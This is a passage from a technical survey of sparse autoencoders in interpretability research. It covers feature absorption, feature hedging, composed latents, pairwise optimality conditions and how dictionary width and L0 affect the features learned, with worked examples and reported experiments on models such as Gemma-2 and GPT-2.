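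Karvonen and colleagues applied the score to more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. They confirmed that absorption falls as L0 rises. They also found that it increased with width for every kind of SAE, although only slightly for one hierarchical design. Reconstruction accuracy did not reliably predict absorption. The "gated" SAEs reconstructed activations better than the "p-annealing" ones but had more absorption. One would expect this if dictionaries with different degrees of absorption can fit the same data equally well.

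Later work has widely adopted the test. *Feature Hedging* (2025) uses the SAEBench version, and *Tree SAE* (2026) follows the original first-letter setup. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) applies the score to language models with some weights removed, and links low L0 to high absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, using GPT-2.

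Published absorption scores are hard to compare. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), SAEs on four layers of Gemma-2-2B have average absorption scores between 24.4% and 36.3%, roughly ten times Dvořák's mean for the same model. The SAEs, the layers and possibly the sparsity were different, and each average in the transcoder paper has a spread of about 20 points. Quoting a single absorption rate for a language model would therefore be misleading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard and audits six of its measures other than absorption. When he re-evaluated the same SAE with a new random seed, some of these varied by 0.2% and others by more than 20%. He left absorption out because it diagnoses one specific failure and does not measure general quality, so the audit doesn't measure how noisy the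 absorption score is.

### What the test requires

Both versions need an already named concept, labelled examples, and a probe that can find the concept in the activations. The original version also needs a model that can perform a task based on the concept. These requirements limit what the test can be used for. Karvonen and colleagues found different patterns in the much smaller Pythia-160M, and attributed this to the model's weaker representation of the concepts they tested. For a property such as deception, there may be no reliable labels for training the probe.

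*Looking for feature absorption automatically* tries to detect absorption without a probe. It searches for latents that have similar effects on the model's output but do not fire on the same token, as "starts with S" and "short" would under full absorption. The post reports that the method doesn't work in practice. The criterion is also ambiguous in principle, because it also fits ordinary feature splitting, such as separate latents for capital L and small l.

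Evidence of absorption in concepts other than spelling is still limited. Dvořák found similar rates for the last letter of a word, but that is also a spelling task. He then tested whether a word begins with a capital, using both methods of detecting an absorbing latent. A version based on projections, which required one dominant latent, detected absorption on 12% of 130 words, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation version found none on 727 candidate words in Gemma-2-2B or 273 in Gemma-2-9B, although Gemma-2-9B answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time.

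Dvořák concludes that the projection version over-reports absorption when a concept is spread over many latents. That is plausible, but the ablation version can miss absorption in such cases, because it counts absorption only when a single latent has a clear lead. The result comes from one property, and the 12% is only modestly above the random baseline. It still shows that a projection onto the probe direction is weaker evidence than an effect on the model's answer.

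"Absorption" can also mean more than one thing. *HiPACE* (2026) distinguishes whether the dictionary contains an atom aligned with the parent from whether latents fail to fire on some of the concept's cases, and classes Chanin and colleagues' metric under the latter. In the worked example, the dictionary at $t=1$ still contains the parent's direction $a$ exactly, but the "dog" latent fails to fire on every labrador. A claim that an SAE "reduces absorption" on the first-letter test is therefore about when latents fire, and does not by itself establish which atoms the dictionary contains.

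### Is absorption an error?

One can object that a silent parent latent is a good encoding. The reconstruction is accurate, and the latent fires exactly when it should if we rename it "dog other than labrador". On this view, the only mistake is the label a person gave it. The test also depends on such labels, since it takes human knowledge of spelling to establish that "short" belongs with the other S words. The SAE does not lose the information either. In the worked example, $A + M = 1$ for every $t$ from 0 to 1, so the two latents together always supply the full amount of "dog".

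This is a fair defence of the SAE as a compressed description, but it is much less convincing when people want to use individual latents as detectors. Chanin and colleagues are concerned with uses like monitoring a model for bias or deceptive behaviour, where a latent that misses some cases gives false assurance. The misses are systematic, so they wouldn't average out over a longer text. In their example, the "starts with S" latent fails on "short".

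Renaming the latent helps only when the exceptions are few and known. A parent may have many children, and the absorbed ones differ between letters and between SAEs, so an accurate name could need a long list of exceptions that someone would first have to find. Adding up the contributions of all the latents would recover the missing cases, but this requires knowing the parent's direction. Anyone who has a probe for that direction can use it as the detector instead of the SAE.

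Absorption also makes the model's behaviour harder to explain or change. An explanation of how the model spells would need to include the main letter latent and every word latent that has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true first letter and switching on the latent for a different letter. With the best SAEs this worked well on average, but it changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing, but they do not show that it caused the failures.

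The "short" example weakens one form of the objection. The probe detects the letter S in the activation for "short" much as it does for other words, and the model can name the letter. The SAE therefore introduced the exception in "starts with S, except for 'short'", at least for spelling. But this evidence about the parent doesn't establish that the right atom for the child is "short" with the starts-with-S component removed, because other computations in the network might use the whole combination as a unit.

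## What an optimal dictionary allows: conditions on pairs of features

The worked example showed that an L1 penalty favours full absorption among dictionaries built from the same two directions. Dorrell, in a preprint of June 2026, derives a condition that rules out nested "dog" and "labrador" latents in any optimal dictionary, whatever its directions. The condition holds at every local minimum of the L1 loss and requires no assumption about how the data arose, so one can also test it on real activations.

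### The condition

Choose one latent, number $j$, and look only at the inputs on which it is off. On each of these inputs, measure every latent relative to its own average over all the data:

$$\tilde z_i = \frac{z_i}{\mathbb{E}[z_i]} - 1.$$

A latent that is off has the value $-1$ on this scale, and a latent firing at exactly its average has the value 0. Each input then gives a point with one coordinate per latent. The *convex hull* of these points is the set of all their weighted averages. At a local minimum,

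$$(-\cos\theta_{j1}, \dots, -\cos\theta_{jK}) \in \mathrm{conv}\{(\tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_K) : z_j = 0\},$$

where $\theta_{ji}$ is the angle between atoms $j$ and $i$. With only two latents the hull is an interval. It runs from the lowest to the highest value that $\tilde z_2$ takes while latent 1 is off, and $-\cos\theta$ has to lie inside it. The same must hold with the latents swapped.

The reason is the same trade as in the worked example: move a small portion $\varepsilon$ of atom 1 into atom 2, and take $\varepsilon z_2$ off latent 1's weight. With the new atom scaled back to length 1, the L1 norm of the code falls on average by $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[z_2](1-\cos\theta)$, which is a gain unless the two atoms coincide. An input on which latent 2 fires while latent 1 is off can block the trade, because latent 1 would need a negative weight there. Adding a constant to latent 1 on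 every input, and correcting for it in the offset $b$, would repair this. But the constant has to be $\varepsilon$ times the largest $z_2$ among such inputs, and every input pays for it. The trade therefore brings no gain if

$$\frac{\max_{z_1=0} z_2}{\mathbb{E}[z_2]} \ge 1 - \cos\theta,$$

which is the upper end of the interval. Running the trade in the other direction gives the lower end.

### Independent, nested and absorbed pairs

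The table shows the condition applied to two independent features, each with weight 1 on a quarter of inputs, and then to the parent (latent 1) and child of the worked example.

| Pair | Latent 2 while latent 1 is off | Latent 1 while latent 2 is off | $-\cos\theta$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 | anything from −1 to 1 | passes |
| True pair, $t=0$ | −1 only | −1 to 3 | 0 | fails |
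| Half absorbed, $t=0.5$ | −1 only | −1 to 3.4 | −0.45 | fails |
| Fully absorbed, $t=1$ | −1 to 19 | −1 to 4 | −0.71 | passes |

Independent sparse features meet the pairwise condition at any angle, because each one covers its full range while the other is off. This makes the pair stable but doesn't guarantee that it is the only solution. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove uniqueness under much stronger assumptions: the features are independent, no two directions have a positive cosine, and two features almost never occur together. Under these assumptions, the true features are the only optimum for an SAE with one latent per feature and the same weights in its encoder and decoder.

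The parent and child fail the condition because "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off. The interval shrinks to the single point $-1$, so the pair could be stable only if $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two atoms identical. This excludes every $t$ below 1, including negative values. At $t=1$ the two latents never fire together, and each fires freely while the other is off.

With more children the outcome is similar. For latents that never fire together, and that are sometimes all off, Dorrell reduces the condition to

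$$\sum_{i \ne j} q_i\,(1-\cos\theta_{ji}) \le 1 \quad \text{for every } j,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of inputs on which latent $i$ fires. Since $1-\cos\theta$ is at most 2, the latents pass at any angles if they fire on no more than half of the inputs between them. Ten breed latents that together cover the quarter of inputs with dogs would therefore pass without any "dog" latent, which is ordinary feature splitting. Absorption is nearly the same solution, with one latent left over for dogs of no listed breed.

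Correlated features can also meet the condition, as long as each sometimes fires strongly while the other is off, which rules out features that always occur together. Closely aligned atoms are also unstable if their two latents are never off at the same time, because their interval then loses its lower end. Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries on artificial data with independent, correlated and never-both-off features, varying the angle between the atoms. The latents mixed the features noticeably only where the condition predicted it.

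The condition is strict about when latents fire but is a poor guide to how far an unstable pair will move. Suppose the child's weight is a hundred times the parent's on one labrador. The true pair still fails, but raising $t$ from 0 to 0.01 stops the "dog" latent from firing on that input, and the pair then passes with almost the true atoms. A pair can also pass despite partial absorption. In the earlier example where one labrador in six lacked the dog feature, the L1 minimum was at $t \approx 0.25$, yet the true pair passes as well, so the condition, though necessary for an optimum, is far from sufficient.

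It also describes an idealised dictionary learner that can choose any non-negative code for each input. A real SAE has to compute its codes with a one-layer encoder, and training can stop short of the optimum. The L1 penalty also matters. Peng and colleagues prove a theorem about dictionaries with a fixed limit on the number of active latents and no L1 penalty. For families of one parent and two children, with one child active at a time and weights that vary widely, they show that a large enough dictionary with near-minimal reconstruction error has latents that fire on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. In one TopK SAE with 131,072 latents, they found 114,762 parent–child pairs, including "Music" and "Jazz". They identified these pairs from correlated firing, so the pairs need not be strictly nested. Still, the result suggests that the L1 penalty makes nested latents unstable,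 and that they are not unstable in every kind of SAE.

Absorption can also have a cause other than the penalty. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats a parent as the set of its children, with no direction of its own. The paper shows that if an encoder can give each family its own latent, then another encoder can move one child into a separate latent and leave the rest of the family together. It connects such patterns to points where no small change to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, reduces the loss, so training might get stuck there. This proves that an SAE can produce the pattern, but experiments are needed to find out how often training reaches it.

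### Checks on a trained SAE

Dorrell tested the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The SAE was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. In a sample of about 65,000 tokens from that text, about 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. They form about 14 million ordered pairs, none of which violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, again without a violation. He also looked for groups of up to 100 latents that jointly violate the condition and found none, though he searched only around the 25 latents that came closest to violating it in a pair.

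The condition is easier to meet than these numbers suggest. The test depends on a maximum, so a single token with the child on and the parent off can be enough to pass. For example, if a child fires on 0.5% of tokens and its atom is perpendicular to the parent's, the pair would pass if the child fired just once without the parent, at a two-hundredth of its usual strength. The test could therefore miss an almost perfect hierarchy.

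The test does fail when the SAE meets unfamiliar activations. Dorrell applied the same SAE, unchanged, to other layers of the model:

| Layer | Share of variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Every violating pair is a strict hierarchy, in which one latent fires only when the other does. The violations are not independent, since 18 of the 22 pairs at layer 6 share one parent. That parent fires on 6–38% of the first 40 tokens of a text at layer 8 but on all of them at layer 6, so any layer 6 latent that fires only early in a text counts as its child.

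English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text, it fires so widely that an English grammar latent for "as" and "like" fires only when it does. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of one that normally responds to islands and beaches.

An L1-trained SAE at its optimum cannot contain strictly nested latents, even if the network represents the hierarchy. So if a researcher finds latents for labradors, poodles and beagles but none for dogs in general, the missing latent is not evidence for or against the network having a general concept of a dog. Nor does a hierarchy between latents show that the concepts are related in the same way, because it can arise simply from one latent firing on everything in an unfamiliar dataset. In the foreign-language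 results, for example, the latents for "as" and French form a hierarchy even though "as" is not a kind of French.

### What may remain in the residual

A dictionary also leaves something out, and Dorrell derives a companion condition for this *residual*, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose a missing feature has the unit direction $u$ and a strength that, after subtracting its mean, is $\bar s$ with variance $\sigma^2$. With the penalty written as $\lambda\|z\|_1$, every atom $d_j$ must satisfy

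$$-d_j^\top u \in \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{conv}\left\{\frac{\bar s}{\sigma^2} : z_j = 0\right\}.$$

The left side measures how closely the atom aligns with the missing feature. The right side depends on how much that feature varies while the latent is off. A larger penalty $\lambda$ widens the interval, so the dictionary can leave out more.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and a dictionary has a "dog" atom along $a$ but leaves "labrador" in the residual. Labradors make up 5% of inputs, so $\bar s = -0.05$ whenever the "dog" latent is off, and $\sigma^2 = 0.0475$. The interval is the single value $-0.053$. A "dog" atom perpendicular to "labrador" is stable only if the interval contains 0, so this one is unstable. The average dog in the data is $a + 0.2b$, so tilting the atom towards $b$ improves the fit. An unrelated feature of the same frequency would give an interval from $-0.053$ to 1, which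 includes 0, so it could stay in the residual.

Weaker dependence has a more limited effect. In Dorrell's example, "yellow" reaches full strength only in daytime but also occurs weakly at night. Leaving it out disturbs a "daytime" atom only if the two directions point partly away from each other.

To test this condition, he calculated the smallest penalty at which the observed residual would be acceptable and divided it by the penalty used in training. A ratio above 1 is a violation. The ratios were between 0.19 and 0.35 on OpenWebText and on English, French and German Wikipedia, and between 1.0 and 1.9 on code. For the main SAE, only four latents exceeded the limit on code, by at most 5%. A much smaller SAE with 768 latents had 18 violations, some of them large. The latents involved fired mostly on spaces, which carry structure in code but rarely in prose. French and German violated the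 pairwise condition but met this one, so the two tests detect different kinds of mismatch.

### Merging a family into one direction

*HiPACE*, another 2026 preprint, examines when a dictionary should represent a whole family by its shared direction instead of representing each child separately. It calls this "absorption", but *merging* is a clearer word, because "absorption" usually means the reverse, where a child's latent takes over the parent's direction.

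In its model the parent has a unit direction $v$, and each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. The vectors $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ sets how distinctive the children are. Several children can be active at once. If $k$ of them are, the activation is $kv$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum of their $r_i$. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a price $\lambda$ for each active latent, so it penalises L0 and not L1. There are two ways to code such an activation:

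- One latent per active child reconstructs it exactly and costs $\lambda k$.
- A single latent along $v$ misses all $k$ distinctive parts. The error is $\alpha^2 k$, and the total cost is $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$.

Merging is at least as cheap when $\lambda(k-1) \ge \alpha^2 k$, that is, when

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the threshold is 0.375. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the objective is 0.9 with separate children and 1.05 with merging. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the values are 1.5 and 1.25, so merging gives the lower objective. As the number of active children grows, the threshold falls towards $\alpha^2 = 0.25$. With only one active child there is no threshold, because both codes use a single latent and the child's is exact. The result therefore doesn't apply to breeds that never occur together. The child atoms here already contain the parent's direction,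 so "separate children" is what the worked example calls full absorption.

*HiPACE* also finds that codes combining the parent's atom with atoms for some of the distinctive parts never beat both pure strategies, but these aren't the only alternatives. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and two active children, one child's atom with a weight of 1.8 leaves an error of 0.45, whereas the parent's atom leaves 0.5. Both codes use one latent, so for $k=2$ merging never has the lowest loss, whatever the sparsity penalty. The threshold marks where two particular strategies have equal loss, which need not be where the best dictionary changes.

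The same method suggests a lower threshold for Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few atoms must reconstruct the activation by themselves. If the first atom learns the parent's direction, using a latent for each distinctive part lowers the loss only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$, however many children are active.

In all 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$ in the synthetic check, the penalty at which merging gave a lower loss for half of the samples with at least two active children was within 15% of the prediction. The check compared the losses of the same two strategies as the prediction, so it mainly confirms that the most common value of $k$ can stand in for the whole mixture. Trained TopK SAEs, which are a better test, changed strategy within one active latent of the predicted point in 12 of 16 cases. The four misses were all in the largest families, where the SAEs kept a parent atom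 alongside atoms for the distinctive parts.

### From the threshold to Pythia-160M

The prediction failed in the first test on a real model. *HiPACE* used families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. It preregistered the prediction that families with a lower threshold would more often have one latent that responds most strongly to all their members, giving a rank correlation of $-0.6$ or below. The correlation over 50 families was $+0.41$. The preprint attributes this to family size, since a single latent is more likely to respond most strongly to every member when the family is small. The correlation nearly disappears after correcting for size.

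The next measure compared atoms instead of firing. It was the match between the dictionary's atoms and the family's shared direction, minus the match between the atoms and the individual children. With family size held constant, this gap's correlation with the threshold had the predicted sign, at $-0.68$ in layer 6 and $-0.93$ in layer 11. The researchers then repeated the test on new families without changing the procedure and obtained $-0.61$ and $-0.91$. Random groupings of children did not produce correlations this large.

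The replication is good evidence for a pattern in the atoms but weaker evidence for the formula. The researchers chose a different definition of the shared direction for each layer, and layer 6's definition did no better than random groupings at layer 11. They also had to use family size in place of $k$, the number of children active at once. For families of four to ten, $k/(k-1)$ varies only between 1.11 and 1.33, and the analysis holds family size constant, so most of the remaining variation in the formula comes from $\alpha^2$. The correlation may therefore mean only that a dictionary captures a shared direction relatively well when the children differ little from it, which many theories would predict.

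The last experiments changed the network's activations at layer 6 and measured the change in the margin between the correct parent category's score and those of the alternatives. Adding the parent's direction raised this margin by a median of 0.0523, and subtracting it lowered the margin by 0.0474. Random directions had almost no effect. But adding a child's direction also raised the margin by 0.0523, as expected if the child's direction contains the parent's, which it does in the model used to derive the threshold. The experiments show that the network responds to the directions the family spans, but they give no reason to prefer a parent atom over a child atom.

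## Correlated features in dictionaries that are too small or too sparse

An SAE can recover features that are correlated but not nested if its dictionary has one latent for each. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with two latents on pairs of such features, and the SAEs recovered both true directions whether the correlation was positive or negative. Errors appear when an SAE has fewer or more latents than there are features, or when it can activate too few latents at once.

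### One latent for two features

Suppose the SAE in the worked example has only one latent. If its atom is the unit vector $d$, the best weight for an activation $x$ is $d^\top x$, which leaves a squared error of $\|x\|^2 - (d^\top x)^2$. The average error is therefore

$$0.30 - d^\top M d, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$M$ is the *second-moment matrix*. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of "dog" and "labrador", and its other entries are the probability that both occur together. The error is smallest when $d$ is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue, 0.262. That eigenvector points along $a + 0.24b$.

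So the best single atom is a mixture of "dog" ($a$) and "labrador" ($b$). Using $a$ alone would reconstruct other breeds perfectly but miss all of $b$ on labradors, with an average error of 0.050. The mixed atom is slightly wrong on every dog but much better than $a$ alone on labradors, which lowers the average error to 0.038. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this mixing *feature hedging*. They trained a single-latent SAE on data with these probabilities, and its latent contained about a quarter as much of $b$ as of $a$, in both the encoder and the decoder.

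The mixture depends on how common the child is. If three quarters of all dogs were labradors, the best direction would be $a + 0.85b$. A stronger L1 penalty does little to prevent the mixing, because the latent has to fire on every dog whether or not its direction includes some $b$.

Hedging and absorption leave different marks on the "dog" latent:

| | Hedging, one latent | Full absorption, two latents |
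|---|---|---|
| Atom | $a + 0.24b$, scaled to length 1 | $a$ |
| Encoder row | the same as the atom | $a - b$ |
| Weight on a labrador | 1.20 | 0 |
| Weight on another breed | 0.97 | 1 |

With one latent, the best coefficient is the input's projection onto the atom, so the encoder and decoder directions match, unlike in absorption. Hedging adds the child's direction to the parent's encoder row, whereas absorption subtracts it.

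The missing feature can also be the parent. The blog post *Broken Latents* (2024) trained a *tied* SAE, whose encoder and decoder share the same weights, with five latents on a toy model with 20 features. Two of the features it represented occurred only when a third, their parent, was present, and the parent had no latent of its own. Both of their latents picked up part of the parent and a negative part of each other, probably to avoid counting the parent twice when both fired. Each latent fired at full strength on its own feature and weakly when the parent occurred alone, which made the mixing visible. Adding a loss term that penalized weak firing restored the true features in this toy model, but the technique did not work well on language models.

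### Correlation without nesting

For features that are not nested, the SAE's constant offset matters. If the latent is off whenever $a$ is absent, and the offset equals the average of the inputs without $a$, then the offset supplies the average amount of $b$ in those inputs. The latent has to represent only how inputs differ from the offset when $a$ is present. The table applies this to the four relations that *Feature Hedging* tests. The last column follows from the same eigenvector calculation, with activations measured from the offset.

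| Relation | Frequency of $b$ when $a$ is present | Frequency of $b$ when $a$ is absent | Amount of $b$ per unit of $a$ in the best atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Independence | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.11 |

The trained SAEs had the same signs. In the independent case, the latent learned $a$ alone and the offset was $0.2b$, as the calculation predicts.

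An L1 penalty can remove the positive mixture if the features are not nested. A latent with some $b$ in its encoder also fires weakly when $b$ occurs alone, which increases the penalty. In the experiment, hedging occurred at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and disappeared at 0.1. The penalty does not remove the negative mixture, because a negative component does not make the latent fire on additional inputs.

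Negative mixtures may be the more common problem in language, where most topics exclude most others. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering a model with this latent would also subtract Harry Potter, and the reverse of a feature's direction might not correspond to anything meaningful in the network.

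### Hedging in language models

When the true features are unknown, we can't tell from an atom alone which features it mixes. *Feature Hedging* instead tests how an SAE's atoms change when it gains latents. It trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, then continued training two copies on the same further 250 million, one with 64 added latents and one without. If an old atom contained part of a missing feature's direction, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature. To compute the *hedging degree*, the paper takes the difference between each old atom's versions in the two SAEs, projects it onto the space spanned by the new atoms, and averages the lengths of these projections. It then subtracts the same quantity computed with 64 random atoms in place of the new ones.

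The measure uses decoders because absorption does not change the parent's atom, but absorption can still affect the result. In the worked example, the "dog" atom moves from $a + 0.24b$ to $a$ when a second latent is added. The projection of this change onto the new atom is 0.23 if the new atom is $b$, but only 0.14 if it is the absorbed atom $(a+b)/\sqrt2$.

For SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree fell steeply as width grew from 128 to 65,536 latents. It was highest at widths of 4,096 and below, and it stayed above zero in every SAE. BatchTopK SAEs had more hedging than SAEs with an L1 penalty. A low L0 also raised the hedging degree of BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a small width did.

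In one case, the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to stylesheet scripts in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that links a page to stylesheets and other files. One would expect this if the "rel" latent had been hedging.

The decline with width is better evidence than the failure to reach zero. Random atoms are a weak control because trained atoms lie in directions where the activations vary, and ordinary drift in the old atoms probably tends to be in the same directions. The score also rises with the number of added latents up to about 250, so its absolute size is hard to interpret.

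### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature but not be allowed to activate enough of them at once. Let $a$ now stand for rain and $b$ for umbrellas. Each occurs alone on 10% of inputs, both occur together on another 10%, and all weights are 1. If only one latent may be active, the true pair misses one of the two features whenever both are present, giving an average error of 0.10. Turning each atom 22.5° towards the other reduces the error to 0.059, but each atom then contains 0.41 of the other feature per unit of its own. If two latents may be active, the true pair has no error, so mixing the features can't improve on it.

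Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for perpendicular features and a tied TopK SAE without an offset. Take an input on which features $i$ and $j$ have weights $m_i$ and $m_j$, but only latent $i$ makes it into the top $k$. Now turn atom $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by adding $\varepsilon$ of that direction and rescaling. The error in the plane of the two features becomes

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2},$$

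which falls at a rate of $2m_im_j$ as $\varepsilon$ rises from zero. On all other inputs, the cost of turning the atom grows only with $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough turn therefore always pays, and the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss.

The proof implies positive mixing for any two features that sometimes compete for the last place, even if they are independent or negatively correlated. The toy SAEs behaved differently. There were five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. An SAE limited to an average L0 of 1.8 moved away from the true dictionary even though training started there. It mixed positively correlated features positively and negatively correlated features negatively, and it did not mix uncorrelated ones. The likely reason is that the SAEs have an offset, which the proof omits. Once an offset supplies the average of what is missing,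 only departures from that average matter, as in the table for hedging.

A larger toy model had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixed, so too high an L0 also causes mixing.

Reconstruction error can't reveal the problem, because the wrong dictionary has the lower error. With L0 limited to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and below the true L0 the mixed dictionary would look better than the correct one on such a plot.

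*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger synthetic test that generates activations from 16,384 known features with correlations and hierarchies. It recommends training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on these activations. None of the five kinds of SAE tested recovered the features perfectly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, improved reconstruction by fitting the accidental overlaps between feature directions, without learning the features themselves.

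Two SAEs with the same data, width and final L0 can also learn different dictionaries if L0 changed differently during training. In the 50-feature model, lowering L0 from 20 to 11 still led to the true features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

### Looking for the right L0

If many atoms contain part of the same feature, they should point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose $c_{\text{dec}}$, the average absolute cosine over all pairs of atoms, as a diagnostic. If two atoms contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. In the toy models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at or near the true L0. For an SAE with 25 latents for 50 features, it was lowest at or near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. Hedging persisted at that L0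 because the missing features had no latents.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum on Llama but a long, shallow valley on layer 5 of Gemma. In both models it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that predict labelled concepts from a few latents also performed best at an L0 of about 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Most public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, which they conclude is too low.

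The agreement with an independent test supports an L0 of 200 but doesn't establish it as the correct value. The best L0 for recognising first letters in the same model was between 25 and 100. The first-letter test relied on a few main latents, whereas one of the probing tests here allowed 16, and a probe that combines 16 latents is less affected when a concept is spread over several of them. There may also be no single correct value, because at an L0 of 750 the distribution of the atoms' readings suggested that some latents were firing too often and others not often enough.

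The researchers recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out clearly wrong settings, especially low ones. $c_{\text{dec}}$ also can't be used to tell why atoms overlap. Full absorption in the worked example gives two atoms with a cosine of 0.71, and so does mixing rain and umbrellas when only one latent may be active.

### Latents for combinations

Extra latents create a different problem, because the dictionary can use them to represent common combinations of features, as Till describes in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. A latent for a pair of features can reduce activity even if the two features also occur alone, provided that their individual latents stay off when it fires. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits Wattenberg and Viégas with a common example, a "red triangle" latent alongside latents for "red" and "triangle".

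For rain and umbrellas, adding the atom $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ lowers the expected L0 from 0.40 to 0.30 and the expected L1 from 0.40 to 0.34. An ordinary encoder can produce this firing pattern. The single latents use $a-b$ and $b-a$, which are both zero when the two features are equally strong, and the combined latent uses $a+b$ with a threshold that neither feature reaches alone. Unlike absorption, this needs no hierarchy. The dictionary still contains both true directions, but their latents now represent "rain without umbrellas" and "umbrellas without rain".

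Till also argues that a *composed latent* of this kind can take the place of a rare feature. Suppose a dictionary already has atoms for rain and umbrellas and has room for one more, with an L1 coefficient of $\lambda = 0.1$. A latent for the combination lowers the average loss by about 0.0056. A latent for an unrelated feature of weight 1 that occurs on a share $r$ of inputs lowers it by about $0.90r$. If the unrelated feature occurs on less than about 0.6% of inputs, the combination lowers the loss more, so the dictionary includes the combination and omits a real feature.

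*Broken Latents* reports that an SAE learned a composed latent even though the features were uncorrelated. The SAE had eight latents for four independent features, each active on 20% of inputs. It learned all four features, one of them twice, and used another latent for the combination of two features. The remaining two latents died. A tied SAE learned exactly the four features and its other latents died, because it cannot switch off a latent without also changing its atom. Tied weights thus helped when there were more latents than features, but they did not prevent hedging in the five-latent experiment.

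Latents for combinations of features can also replace the latents for single features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested SAEs on data with two colours and two shapes, stored in only two dimensions. The SAEs usually learned colour-shape pairs across a hundredfold range of learning rates and L1 penalties. When 75% of the inputs showed a colour or a shape alone, more SAEs found the true features, but not reliably. This setting favours pairs because there are only as many pairs as features, four of each. Ten colours and ten shapes would make 100 pairs from 20 features, and according to the post, SAEs should find the true features when there are many rare combinations.

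### Why no single width is safe

The two examples respond differently as an SAE with a small L1 penalty gets wider:

| Number of latents | Dog and labrador | Rain and umbrellas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a + 0.24b$ | an equal mixture of $a$ and $b$ |
| 2 | $a$ and $a+b$ | close to $a$ and $b$ |
| 3 | $a$ and $a+b$, with one latent unused | $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ |

One dictionary width recovers nearly the true pair of features for rain and umbrellas, but no width does for dogs and labradors, because absorption begins as soon as hedging stops. Dictionaries trained on language models show the same trade-off. As width increases, hedging decreases, but absorption increases and broad latents tend to split into narrower ones.

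No single width suits all features, because they vary widely in frequency. At a given width, an SAE may already have latents for combinations of common features while many rare features still have no latent of their own. The same dictionary can then contain composed and absorbed latents for common features and hedged latents for rare ones.

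## How the answer changes with dictionary size

Even if no single width suits every feature, dictionaries might still converge as they grow, with each larger one keeping the features that smaller ones found and adding those they missed. The first comparisons gave mixed results. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. Replacing a broad latent with several narrower ones in this way is called *feature splitting*.

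A wider dictionary may split the information in a narrower one more finely, add new information, or do both. In 2024, another Anthropic team found that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent at all.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

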